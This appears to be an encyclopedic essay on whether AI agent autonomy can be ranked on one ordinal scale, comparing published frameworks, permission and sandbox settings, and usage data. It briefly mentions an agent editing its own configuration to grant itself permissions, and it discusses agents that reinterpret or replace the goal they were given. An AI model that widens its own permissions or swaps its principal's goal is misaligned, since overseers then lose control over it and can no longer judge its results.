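# Whether AI agent autonomy can be captured by a single ordinal scale

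## What does an autonomy level say about an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through software tools or machines to complete a task. Where a chatbot would answer a question about flights, an agent can open the airline's website, compare the fares and book a seat. An agent acts for a principal, which can be a person, an organisation or another system, and agents differ greatly in how much they need from their principal during a task. Researchers, companies and regulators commonly describe that difference with a level of autonomy, a single rank on a scale from tools that a person operates step by step to systems that run alone. Critics think that autonomy has several parts and that a single rank can hide the part that matters for safety.

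Autonomy, loosely defined, is the extent to which an agent acts without outside direction or control. Most of the dispute is over how to make that definition precise, and the meaning of "agent" is almost as unsettled. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition concerns the agent's relation to a person, while Anthropic's concerns what controls the program. Either is a reasonable meaning of autonomy, and scales of autonomy levels differ in the same way.

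An agent can fix a bug with more or less human involvement. The programmer can read every edit it proposes and approve every command before it runs, or describe the bug, go to lunch and come back to a finished patch. The agent may have the same capability in both cases, meaning that it can do the same things well, but in the second the programmer leaves it more to do alone.

Developers have a practical reason to rank agents by autonomy, since they must decide how often their product stops and waits for a person. Companies that deploy agents want to know which ones need close review. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for classifying a company's in-house agents by risk, assigns each agent one of five autonomy levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a five-level ladder that one large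 enterprise adopted for its governance reviews, which places some AI coding tools at the third level and advanced coding agents at the fourth. The EU's AI Act also defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", and the US standards institute NIST and the OECD use nearly the same phrase, as the legal analysis *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out. The phrase assumes that autonomy has levels but doesn't specify what they are.

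### Ranks and distances

Nearly all of these ladders are ordinal scales, which rank categories without specifying how far apart they are. In a race, for example, the winner may finish a minute ahead of the runner-up, who finishes a tenth of a second ahead of third place, but the finishing places show only the order.

On an interval scale, by contrast, equal steps represent equal differences. The clock times at which the runners finished form an interval scale, because the gap from 10:04 to 10:06 is the same as the gap from 10:30 to 10:32. The numbers on an ordinal scale can be replaced by any others in the same order without losing information, so places 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be 1, 5 and 90. On an interval scale, only changes of the form x′ = ax + b, with a greater than zero, preserve all the information, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

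Because the levels are ordinal, an agent at level 4 is not twice as autonomous as one at level 2, and the step from level 1 to level 2 need not be as big as the step from 4 to 5. The average level of a company's agents also has no definite meaning, because it depends on which numbers someone chose for the levels.

An ordinal scale places any two things it ranks in order or in a tie, without measuring how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race do this for runners. A scale of autonomy levels likewise implies that, of any two AI agents, either one is more autonomous or both are equally autonomous.

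### Where the ladders came from

Ordinal scales of automation are much older than language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the person. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they had proposed the levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and had never intended the list as a guide to design.

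The best-known later scale is the six-level scheme for driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body, also published as ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). At Levels 0 to 2, a person does part or all of the driving. At Levels 3 to 5, the system does all of it while engaged. At Level 3, a person must stand ready to take over. At Level 4, the system recovers from its own failures but works only under limited conditions, and Level 5 removes those limits. The standard calls its levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers name different divisions of labour and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3.

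### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever issued the original request, whether a person or another AI agent. Each of the five levels is named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

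They mainly argue that a level is a design decision, separate from capability. They illustrate this with an example in which only the level changes. The agent is built on a model that can operate a computer's graphical interface. At every level, it has the same tools (web browsing, code execution and document writing), works on the same computer, which it shares with the user, and receives the same request to help the user understand what generative AI has done to the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

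At level 1, the user is an operator who does the planning, and the agent helps on demand. For example, the agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, offers a summary when the user reads a report, and proposes completions when the user opens a code editor to chart data. It takes only actions that the user has invoked or approved.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly to give the agent the job of reading and summarising reports and keep the hypotheses and data analysis. The two then work in parallel. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over the agent's work at any moment, for example if it starts repeating a search or inventing references.

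The user may lose that power to take over at level 3, where the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out most of the work, asking for the user's knowledge and preferences as it goes. For example, if the user thinks the statistics should wait until the research questions are ready, they tell the agent, and it rewrites the plan. The user can pause the work, but can influence its content only by sending the agent comments and requests for changes.

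At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows the user its plan but does not ask for comments. It turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, such as a login screen or a missing access key, or when a consequential step needs approval. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference from level 3 with an agent preparing to write a report. The level 4 agent decides on a casual document in bullet points and asks the user for a yes or no, whereas a level 3 agent might first ask what the user wants from the report.

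At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent takes the request and returns a finished report with code analysis and figures. The user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

### Control over the program

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define agents as software systems that can create "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", and place them on what they call a sliding scale. Its five levels, which they adapted from earlier work, reflect how much of a program's course the model determines and how much the human developers wrote in advance.

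| Rung | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything |
| Router | Which branch the program takes, and so when a function runs | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including the inputs it receives | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist |
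| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which the system writes and executes | Nothing |

A program for handling customer email could operate at any of these levels. At the lowest level, the model summarises a message and the program prints the summary. At the second, a router sends complaints one way and invoices another. At the third, the model picks a search tool and fills in the customer's name. At the fourth, a multi-step agent keeps searching, reading and drafting until the model judges the case closed. At the highest, the model finds that no tool fits, writes a new one and runs it.

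These descriptions barely mention the user. Mitchell and colleagues say that higher rungs go with less user input, but they place a system on a rung by its program structure, not by how often it consults the user or seeks approval.

### One coding agent on both ladders

Based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025, Feng and colleagues place Replit Agent, a commercial product that builds software from a plain-language description, at level 3 on a scale that goes up to 5. At this level, the user acts as a consultant. They also place GitHub's Copilot agent at level 3, and the coding agents Devin and SWE-agent at level 4.

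Mitchell and colleagues do not rate the product, but it writes code at a user's request and runs it, which is almost word for word how they describe their highest level. Elsewhere in the paper they define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", so a strict reader could argue that an agent confined to a sealed-off test environment is not fully autonomous. On the plainer wording in their scale, though, an ordinary coding agent is fully autonomous, while on the other scale it is in the middle.

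A rating mistake probably doesn't explain why the coding agent gets different levels on the two ladders. Suppose its owner changes a setting so that it must get approval before every action. The agent drops towards level 1 on the ladder of user roles but stays at the same level on the ladder of program control, because the model still writes the code that runs.

Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs all day in the background, processing large volumes of sums with nobody watching. This agent ranks above the approval-bound coding agent on the user-involvement ladder but below it on the program-control ladder, since it can only call a function that somebody else wrote.

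Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" only for the user's involvement and "agency" for the capacity to form and carry out an intention. A narrow set of tools restricts agency, so the calculator agent has high autonomy and low agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) builds on that distinction with two ordinal scales, one for how people and agents divide control and review, and one for how far an agent can reach.

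Other scales use different criteria. On a scale from 0 to 5 by the researcher Mirsky, an agent at level 3 must recognise when a task exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studied at level 2 because they could not do this reliably, even though they could send email, manage files and execute shell commands (direct instructions to a computer's operating system).

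Lassiter and Bent sort the autonomy scales in their survey into those that grade the agent's performance of tasks, such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, those that grade the agent's role, and those that grade the user's role. A reader therefore learns little from "level 4" without knowing which scale it comes from. Even then, the reader learns only one thing about the agent, such as how often it turns to its user or whether the model writes the code.

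### Three claims behind a level

Anyone who uses an autonomy level to decide how much to worry about an agent assumes that autonomy comes in degrees, that the degrees form a single order, and that this order is useful for judging safety. Each of these assumptions needs separate support.

The least demanding claim is that autonomy comes in degrees, and it is all that Sheridan and Verplank needed to argue against the all-or-nothing view of automation. *Mind The Gap* disputes it, arguing that regulators who speak of levels mistake a break in how systems are built for a point on a continuous spectrum. There may well be such a break between programs that follow a fixed script and those in which a model picks the next step. But the claim still looks safe, because systems of the second kind differ from one another. Feng's five versions of the research agent run on the same model with the same tools,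 yet they plainly leave different amounts of work to the user.

Saying that the degrees of autonomy form a single order is a much stronger claim. People's size is a fair comparison. Someone both taller and heavier than a neighbour is bigger, but a tall thin person and a short stout one can't be ranked until somebody decides how much height counts relative to weight. The coding agent that waits for approval and the calculator agent that nobody watches seem to be a similar pair. A defender of single scales can reply that the problem comes from mixing two subjects, and that every agent can be ranked again if "autonomy" means only the user's role. That does restore the order, provided the user's role is itself one thing, but the scale then leaves out the agent's reach, which has to be checked separately.

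A correct ordering of agents by autonomy could be useless for judging safety, while a rough scale that misplaces some pairs of agents could still be good enough to pick out the ones that need a closer look. The claim that risk rises with autonomy therefore needs its own evidence. Mitchell and colleagues state that the more control a user cedes, the more risks to people arise. They collected statements about agents from product material, industry surveys and news articles, listed fourteen values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and reasoned about how a higher level of autonomy affects each. They conclude that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with the level, and they find both gains and risks for efficiency and assistance. They base these conclusions on reasoning about the values, not on a count of accidents at each level.

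Feng and colleagues, however, describe two agents at different levels that pose similar risks in practice. One, at level 5, can earn money on its own. The other, at level 4, can do so once a user clicks to approve. A test of unaided performance might make the second look safer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which grades automated research systems on six levels of human intervention, calls for risk, reliability and capability to be listed separately beside the level. The need for a separate risk entry raises the question of how much risk the level itself captures.

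## Which parts of autonomy can vary independently?

Some researchers already rate agents on several properties at once. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agents separately on autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality, and profile systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo and a Waymo self-driving car. Lassiter and Bent count autonomy as one of five dimensions of what they call agenticness. Both schemes still give autonomy a single grade, but the critics argue that autonomy should be divided too.

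Testing that claim requires parts of autonomy that an outsider could rate. Five candidates are what an agent can reach, what it may do without approval, how long it runs before anyone reviews its work, how much say it has over its goal, and who deals with its failures. Each row of the table is a separate ordinal scale, so a 2 for permissions and a 2 for goal latitude don't necessarily represent the same amount of autonomy.

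| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action scope | Reads only | One kind of tool or environment | A fixed set of several systems | General-purpose tools with open network access |
| Permissions | Nothing without approval | Reading and its own notes | Most actions, with listed exceptions | Everything within its reach |
| Check-in interval | After each action | Up to an hour | Up to a working day | Overnight or longer |
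| Goal latitude | Carries out an exact instruction | Fills in the details of a stated goal | Picks goals within a brief | May replace the brief |
| Fallback responsibility | A person notices and repairs failures | The agent notices, stops and alerts a person | The agent repairs routine failures and hands over the rest | The agent must recover alone |

### Reach and permissions

Action scope is the range of actions an agent can technically take and environments it can technically reach. An inspector would list the agent's tools, the folders and networks open to it, and the accounts it can log into. Instructions don't count, so if an owner tells an agent never to open the payroll folder but nothing blocks access, the folder is still within its scope.

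OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a scope setting in Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex runs its model's commands in a sandbox, a restricted area that the computer's operating system enforces. In read-only mode, the agent can read files. In workspace mode, it can also write in the current project folder. Full access removes the sandbox. A user can turn off approval prompts in any of the three modes. With prompts off, switching from read-only to full access moves the agent from 0 to 3 on action scope, but it still never asks for approval.

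An agent's permissions are the actions within its reach that it may take without approval, and the credentials it uses to take them. To rate them, an inspector would read the approval rules and check whose account the agent uses. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. In acceptEdits mode, it can edit files in the working folder without asking. Switching between these modes changes when the agent needs approval but doesn't change its tools. Anthropic describes reach as separate from permissions and controlled by the sandbox.

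A single permission rating can cover quite different rules. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) presents a system in which coding agents help scientists run large computations. By default, the system lets an agent edit the user's workflow and data folders freely, but the agent must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder. It must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. All of these rules fall under one level, "approve", on the system's three-level scale. That level would probably be a 2 in the table above.

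The home folder rule exists because an agent that could write there might edit its own configuration and give itself new permissions. Codex similarly keeps its configuration folder read-only, even inside a project the agent can otherwise edit. Action scope and permissions therefore stay separate only while the agent can't edit the configuration that sets its permissions.

A permissions rating also doesn't measure how carefully people read the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these prompts, uses older research on Android phone permissions to argue that showing users a prompt does not ensure they understand it.

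### Check-ins, goals and failures

The check-in interval is how long, or for how many actions, an agent runs before a person reviews its work. Approving a command doesn't count as a review, because the person sees one proposed step and may never look at what the agent has produced so far. An inspector would look for a review schedule and check the logs to see whether anyone followed it. Anthropic's Claude Code has a `--max-turns` option that limits how many turns the agent takes in a run without a user present. Raising the limit from 3 to 300 lets the agent run longer without changing its tools, approval rules or task.

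Some settings change two parts of autonomy at once. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, which widens the agent's permissions. Anthropic notes that the mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so it tends to check in less often. This pairing is a design choice, since Anthropic also offers a "Proactive" style for people who want more autonomous behaviour in a mode that still prompts them for permission.

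Goal latitude is how far an agent may choose or change what it is trying to achieve. Choosing goals may or may not differ in kind from choosing methods, but a task can clearly be defined more tightly or more loosely. "Fix only the bug in this ticket" gives the agent little latitude, while "go through the tickets and fix whatever matters most" gives it much more. To rate goal latitude, an inspector would compare the task and the standing instructions with what the agent actually took on. Claude Code users can add their own instruction to the standing ones, but this is a weaker control than a sandbox because it relies on the model to follow the instruction, so the inspector can't establish the rating from the settings alone.

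Fallback responsibility is the duty to notice a failure and recover from it, and it also separates Level 3 from Level 4 on the driving scale. An inspector would cause a harmless error and watch whether the agent retries, undoes the damage, stops or carries on as if nothing had happened, then ask who is on call. Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026) describes a feature called outcomes that moves some of this work away from people. The user defines a good result, and a separate grader checks each attempt and sends the agent back to revise until it passes. If a user adopts this feature but still reads the work at the same time every morning, only fallback responsibility has changed.

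*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent from its orchestration code, the program that connects the model to its tools. Inspectors might then not need to run the agent, which would avoid some of the cost and risk of live tests. This should work well for tools, approval rules and run limits, but it would probably miss how the user words the task and which engineer is on call.

### Four invented agents

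Four imaginary agents show how the ratings can combine.

A web research agent works overnight in a sandbox on a brief such as "find out why battery prices fell". It can browse and take notes but needs approval for anything else. It decides which questions to pursue, retries failed searches, and leaves harder problems for the morning.

A payments agent settles supplier invoices that match a purchase order. It can use only the payment system, but it makes payments there without asking anyone. A clerk reviews the payments every hour, and the agent stops and alerts the clerk if one bounces.

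A coding assistant has a command line, a browser and open network access. It can read anything but requests approval before changing anything. The programmer checks its work a few times an hour, and finds and fixes its mistakes.

An operations agent keeps a company's website running with a fixed set of server and monitoring tools. It may restart or delete anything those tools can reach. Nobody is scheduled to review its work, and if it breaks something overnight, it has to recover by itself.

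| Agent | Action scope | Permissions | Check-in interval | Goal latitude | Fallback responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web researcher | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Payments agent | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coding assistant | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Operations agent | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Some pairs of profiles can be ranked without judging which dimension matters more. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The operations agent dominates the payments agent because the two tie on permissions and the operations agent is higher on every other dimension.

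The other five pairs are incomparable because each agent exceeds the other in at least one respect. The operations agent comes close to dominating both the web researcher and the coding assistant, but the researcher has more latitude over its goals and the coding assistant has a wider action scope. The researcher runs for longer than the payments agent, which has wider permissions, and longer than the coding assistant, which has a wider action scope. The payments agent has wider permissions than the coding assistant but a narrower action scope.

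A sceptic could fairly object that somebody chose these agents to make the point. It helps to know what chance would produce. With five dimensions and four ratings each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible profiles. Suppose two agents get their ratings at random, with every rating equally likely and no connection between dimensions. On any one dimension, 10 of the 16 possible pairs of ratings put the first agent at least as high as the second. The chance that this happens on all five is (10/16)⁵, or about 9.5%. Taking away the tiny chance of identical profiles, and doubling because either agent could be the higher one, gives

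2 × [(10/16)⁵ − (1/4)⁵] ≈ 0.19.

So about one pair in five would have an order, close to the one in six among the invented agents. If the dimensions always rose together, every pair would have an order or be tied.

The result also depends on what counts as autonomy. Feng and colleagues put an agent's tools under "agency", so they would leave out action scope. Without it, the web researcher and the operations agent both dominate the coding assistant, and three of the six pairs can be ranked. Leaving out goal latitude as well raises the count to five. A narrow enough definition therefore comes close to a single ordinal scale, but it still leaves the researcher, which runs all night with few permissions, unranked against the payments agent, which spends money freely and gets a review every hour.

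### What can be built and what people use

Dimensions of autonomy are logically independent if a developer could build an agent with any combination of ratings. They are statistically independent if, among the agents people use, a rating on one dimension gives no information about the others. Height and weight are logically but not statistically independent, which is why clothing sizes work tolerably well.

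There is a strong case that action scope and permissions are logically independent. OpenAI lists a combination of settings for automated jobs in which Codex can only read files and never asks for approval. That agent scores 0 on action scope but 3 on permissions, because it needs no approval for anything it can do. If the user turns approval prompts back on, the agent can ask to edit files or use the network, so it can end up doing more than it could when it never asked.

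An agent could need approval for every action and still run all night without a person reviewing its work. Codex, for example, can send approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of the user. Some other combinations are possible but foolish, such as making an agent responsible for recovering from failures while denying it permission to change anything.

It is harder to tell whether the parts are statistically independent, and there are reasons to expect either a positive or a negative correlation. Someone who comes to trust an agent may give it more tools, fewer prompts and longer jobs at the same time. But owners also tighten one control so that they can loosen another. Internally, OpenAI lets the reviewer agent handle approval requests, but keeps Codex in a sandbox and limits which network destinations it can reach. If many owners do the same, wide permissions will tend to go with a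 narrow scope.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best-known usage data, drawn from millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on the company's models.

Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, meaning that the agent never had to wait for approval. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops), while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

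Experienced users give the agent more autonomy when autonomy is measured by approvals, but less when it is measured by how often a person steps in. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

That explanation is plausible, but the figures are weaker evidence for independence than they may seem. They are separate averages for groups of users, so they don't show whether auto-approved sessions are the ones with more interruptions. Approval prompts and interruptions are also partly substitutes, since a user answering a prompt can redirect the agent without interrupting it. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway. Because manual approval was the default at the time,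 part of the rise in auto-approval may just be people finding the setting.

The study does establish that neither count can substitute for the other. A company that tracked only approvals would conclude that its experienced staff were supervising less, when many of them may be watching closely.

Other results in the same study point the other way. Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among customers' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Yet Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

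### Do the dimensions rise together in practice?

A defender of single scales can accept that any combination of ratings is possible but argue that most are rare. On this view, someone who trusts an agent to run overnight has usually also given it good tools, wide permissions and loose instructions. One number would then summarise the five ratings well enough, as a shirt size summarises several body measurements.

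Several later findings suggest that goal latitude and the check-in interval rise together. The clearest comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It used a model to sort the decisions in each session into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and execution. The agent took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions. Planning includes the choice of approach, though, so it is not a measure of goal latitude alone.

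*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across users in OpenAI's data. Heavy users of Codex gave it longer and more complex tasks, ran more agents at once, and made more use of "skills", reusable packages of instructions that can include connections to other software. To the extent that skills widen what an agent can reach, action scope rises with run length. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the recent daily total was about 71 hours, a count that adds together agents running at the same time. Three agents running around the clock would reach about that total even if someone reviewed each of them every ten minutes, so the total measures how much work people delegate but not how closely they supervise it.

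The longest runs are getting longer. In the February study, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, used data from companies' Claude Code sessions in spring 2026 and put the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes, though for whole sessions rather than turns. People were active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile.

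That last contrast is weaker support for a single scale than it appears, because much of it follows from how the analysis defines a turn. A turn ends when the user next steps in, so a long turn is almost bound to contain little human activity. Turn length can also mislead, as in one case where an agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

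Other data show that permissions and goals can vary separately. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses almost all permission prompts. Most of the individual prompts were probably for harmless commands, and users may reject a plan just to get a better draft. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that many people delegate the individual steps but keep control over the direction of the work.

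The pattern looks similar outside coding. Anthropic (2026) gave three outside research groups access to aggregated data on its users' conversations from April and May. One of them, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, even though more than half involved consequential work. In the study of 400,000 sessions, experts set off about twelve actions per prompt and novices about five. A model rated their expertise partly on how precisely they framed their directions, so longer runs can evidently go with precise instructions as well as loose ones.

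A single number can summarize the five dimensions well only if they are strongly correlated. For a rough estimate, suppose that the ratings have no measurement error, that they all have equal spread, and that every pair has the same correlation r, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The best single weighted sum then captures a share (1 + 4r)/5 of the total variation. That share is 84% at r = 0.8, which would make a good summary, but only 60% at r = 0.5, which would leave out two-fifths of the variation between agents.

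We can't yet estimate r for that formula from these studies, because none of them measures all five dimensions on the same agents. They use skills as a rough proxy for action scope and barely cover fallback responsibility. They also deal mostly with coding, where tests catch many mistakes and people may be more willing to loosen several controls together. Among coding agents, the data show that goal latitude and run length are probably connected, and there is some evidence that heavier users loosen several controls at once. The data don't support extending these findings to payments agents or agents that do research overnight.

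Product defaults could also change the correlations, even if people trust their agents no more or less than before. By November 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the usual starting point for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal. New users there begin with wider permissions and an agent that is less likely to stop for questions, so these two features will look more closely linked in future data. A company could start to check this in its own logs, because the optional usage records in OpenAI's Codex include the sandbox mode and approval policy at the start of each conversation.

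## Is choosing goals a different kind of autonomy from choosing methods?

Suppose a company tells an agent to "reduce our cloud bill". The agent may be free to choose how to do that, and it may also be free to decide that the bill isn't the real problem and work on something else. People call both freedoms autonomy, and researchers have argued since the 1990s about how the two are related. If they are different kinds of autonomy, a single ordinal scale needs a rule for ranking an agent that has a lot of one and little of the other.

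### Executive and goal autonomy

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi drew this distinction early, in *Guarantees for autonomy in cognitive agent architecture* (1995). He treats autonomy as a relation, so an agent is always autonomous from something, such as its surroundings or another agent. He divides autonomy from other agents into executive and motivational autonomy. In his 2011 lecture slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, he describes motivational autonomy as having goals of one's own and calls it the true form.

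*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) uses three categories of autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy decides only on the execution of a plan that its client has fully specified. With planning autonomy, it chooses its own plan for reaching the client's goal. With goal autonomy, it may have or find its own goals.

They then put goal autonomy aside and argue that the rest of autonomy increases along several dimensions. An agent gains autonomy when the client specifies the task more loosely, does less of the checking, or hands over more decisions. These can vary independently, so autonomy over methods has more than one part even when goals are excluded. For example, a client might dictate every step but never look at the result, or leave the plan open and inspect everything the agent returns.

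Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, make goals the whole test. They define three nested categories in a formal specification language:

- An object has a set of actions it can perform and a set of attributes.
- An agent is an object with at least one goal, which may belong to somebody else.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can lead it to generate goals.

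On these definitions, a coffee cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, because it serves that person's goal. It can't be autonomous, because it can't generate a goal. Unlike goals, motivations don't describe a state of the world. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno conclude that autonomy "either exists or it does not."

Luck and d'Inverno's example of a factory robot shows how much depends on where motivations come from. The robot has three, which they label achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals about fitting tyres to cars, but it switches to recharging when its power runs low and to resting when it might overheat. They count it as autonomous because nobody imposes these goals on it. Yet an engineer presumably decided that achievement would mean fitting tyres. If motivations can come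 from a designer, then a fairly simple program with a few standing priorities counts as autonomous. If the robot must also choose its motivations, it needs some further basis for choosing them, and the same question arises about where that basis comes from.

Other researchers think of autonomy as independence, which has degrees. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe report in *Autonomy* (2003) that Brainov and Hexmoor distinguish autonomy from the user, from the environment (which varies with how predictable the environment is) and from a group, meaning freedom from interference by its other members. Barber and Martin, discussed in the same chapter, judge autonomy by who makes the decisions. An agent has complete autonomy if it decides alone, less as more agents share in its decisions, and none if it only follows commands.

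Luck and colleagues accept independence as a useful practical approximation of autonomy but deny that the two are the same. An agent can depend on others to achieve a goal it chose itself. They also say, in a parenthesis, that their all-or-nothing view ignores possible degrees of goal generation. That is a large exception, since most users of present agents have to decide about those degrees. Hexmoor used both ideas at different times. *A model of absolute autonomy and power* (Hexmoor, 2002) describes an absolute sense of autonomy as an agent's liberty over its own preferences.

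### Reducing a cloud bill with four degrees of latitude

In this example, the company pays $50,000 a month, of which $20,000 goes to servers for customers, $10,000 to test servers, $15,000 to storage and $5,000 to data transfer. The four versions of the request below match goal latitude ratings from 0 to 3.

At 0, the company sets the steps. It tells the agent to shut down the test servers at 8 every evening and restart them at 7 every morning. The servers are off for 11 hours a day, which saves about $4,600 a month if the provider charges by the hour. An engineer checks the work by comparing the agent's log with the instructions.

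At level 1, the agent chooses the steps. The company asks it to halve the cost of the test servers, and the agent may shut them down at night, rent smaller machines or run several tests on one machine. The engineer now checks the bill for the test servers and makes sure the tests still run.

At level 2, the agent also chooses subgoals. The company wants the whole bill below $40,000 and lets the agent decide where to save. The agent sets out to save $7,500 by halving the storage charge and a little over $2,500 on the test servers. The total is still easy to check, but somebody should also ask whether storage was a sensible place to cut, since halving the charge might mean deleting backups that the engineers wanted to keep.

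At 3, the agent may reinterpret or replace the objective. It notices that the bill has grown because the company has more customers, so it interprets the request as being about cost per customer and lets the total rise. Or it decides that slow web pages lose the company more money than the servers cost, and rents faster servers. If the next bill is $55,000, the engineer can't tell from that figure whether the agent failed.

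The first three versions leave the agent more and more to decide, but the company still has a standard for judging the result. In the last version, the agent can also change that standard. This looks like the best argument for a difference in kind, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent has motivations or a will of its own.

### Where a method becomes a goal

The line between goals and methods is harder to draw inside a real task, because a subgoal is both a method of reaching a larger goal and a goal in its own right. To the finance director, halving the storage charge is a method of lowering the bill. If the agent passes that job to a second agent, halving the storage charge becomes the second agent's goal, and deleting old backups is one method of reaching it.

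Falcone and Castelfranchi define a task as a pair τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the result it produces. Anyone who delegates an action therefore also delegates some result, and anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action, though they may not know which. On this account, the company always delegates both a method and a goal, but it can specify each more or less fully.

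The chain also continues above the request. The company presumably wants a lower bill to make more profit, and it wants profit for further reasons. The goal a person gives an agent is usually in the middle of such a chain, so an agent that abandons it may be serving a goal above it.

Castelfranchi distinguishes instrumental goals, which are means, from terminal goals, which are ends, and holds that a means gets its value from its end. This suggests a test for an agent that halves the amount of stored data only to lower the bill. If the provider made storage free, the agent should stop deleting data, because deletion would no longer save money. If it carried on, the means would have become an end, a kind of change that Castelfranchi lists among the ways an agent can acquire new terminal goals. The test is hard to apply to a finished task, though, because as long as storage costs money, an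 agent behaves the same way whether it treats reducing storage as a means or as an end.

An agent can also depart from its instructions in order to be helpful. Falcone and Castelfranchi sort such help by what the agent changes:

| Type of help | What the agent does | If the company asks it to shut down test servers at night |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Does what the client delegated | Shuts them down |
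| Overhelp | Keeps the client's plan and goes further | Shuts them down and also removes unused storage |
| Critical help | Gets the requested result by another plan | Moves the tests to cheaper machines that save as much |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and goes further | Moves the tests and also removes unused storage |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client overlooked, without fully achieving the requested result | Leaves the servers on because a nightly safety test needs them |

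The last row is a change of goal, and the company might be grateful for it, but Falcone and Castelfranchi expect conflicts even from well-meant initiative. The agent's change may interfere with the rest of the client's plan, the client may know it won't work, or the agent may have had no authority to make it. They also describe a general trade-off in which an agent that is better at solving problems and choosing between alternatives is more likely to do something the client didn't expect.

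### Can both kinds share one ladder?

Falcone and Castelfranchi's categories appear to form an ordinal scale, from executive to planning to goal autonomy. This order works if every agent allowed to choose its goals is also allowed to choose its methods. It fails for an agent that may choose its goals but must follow prescribed methods.

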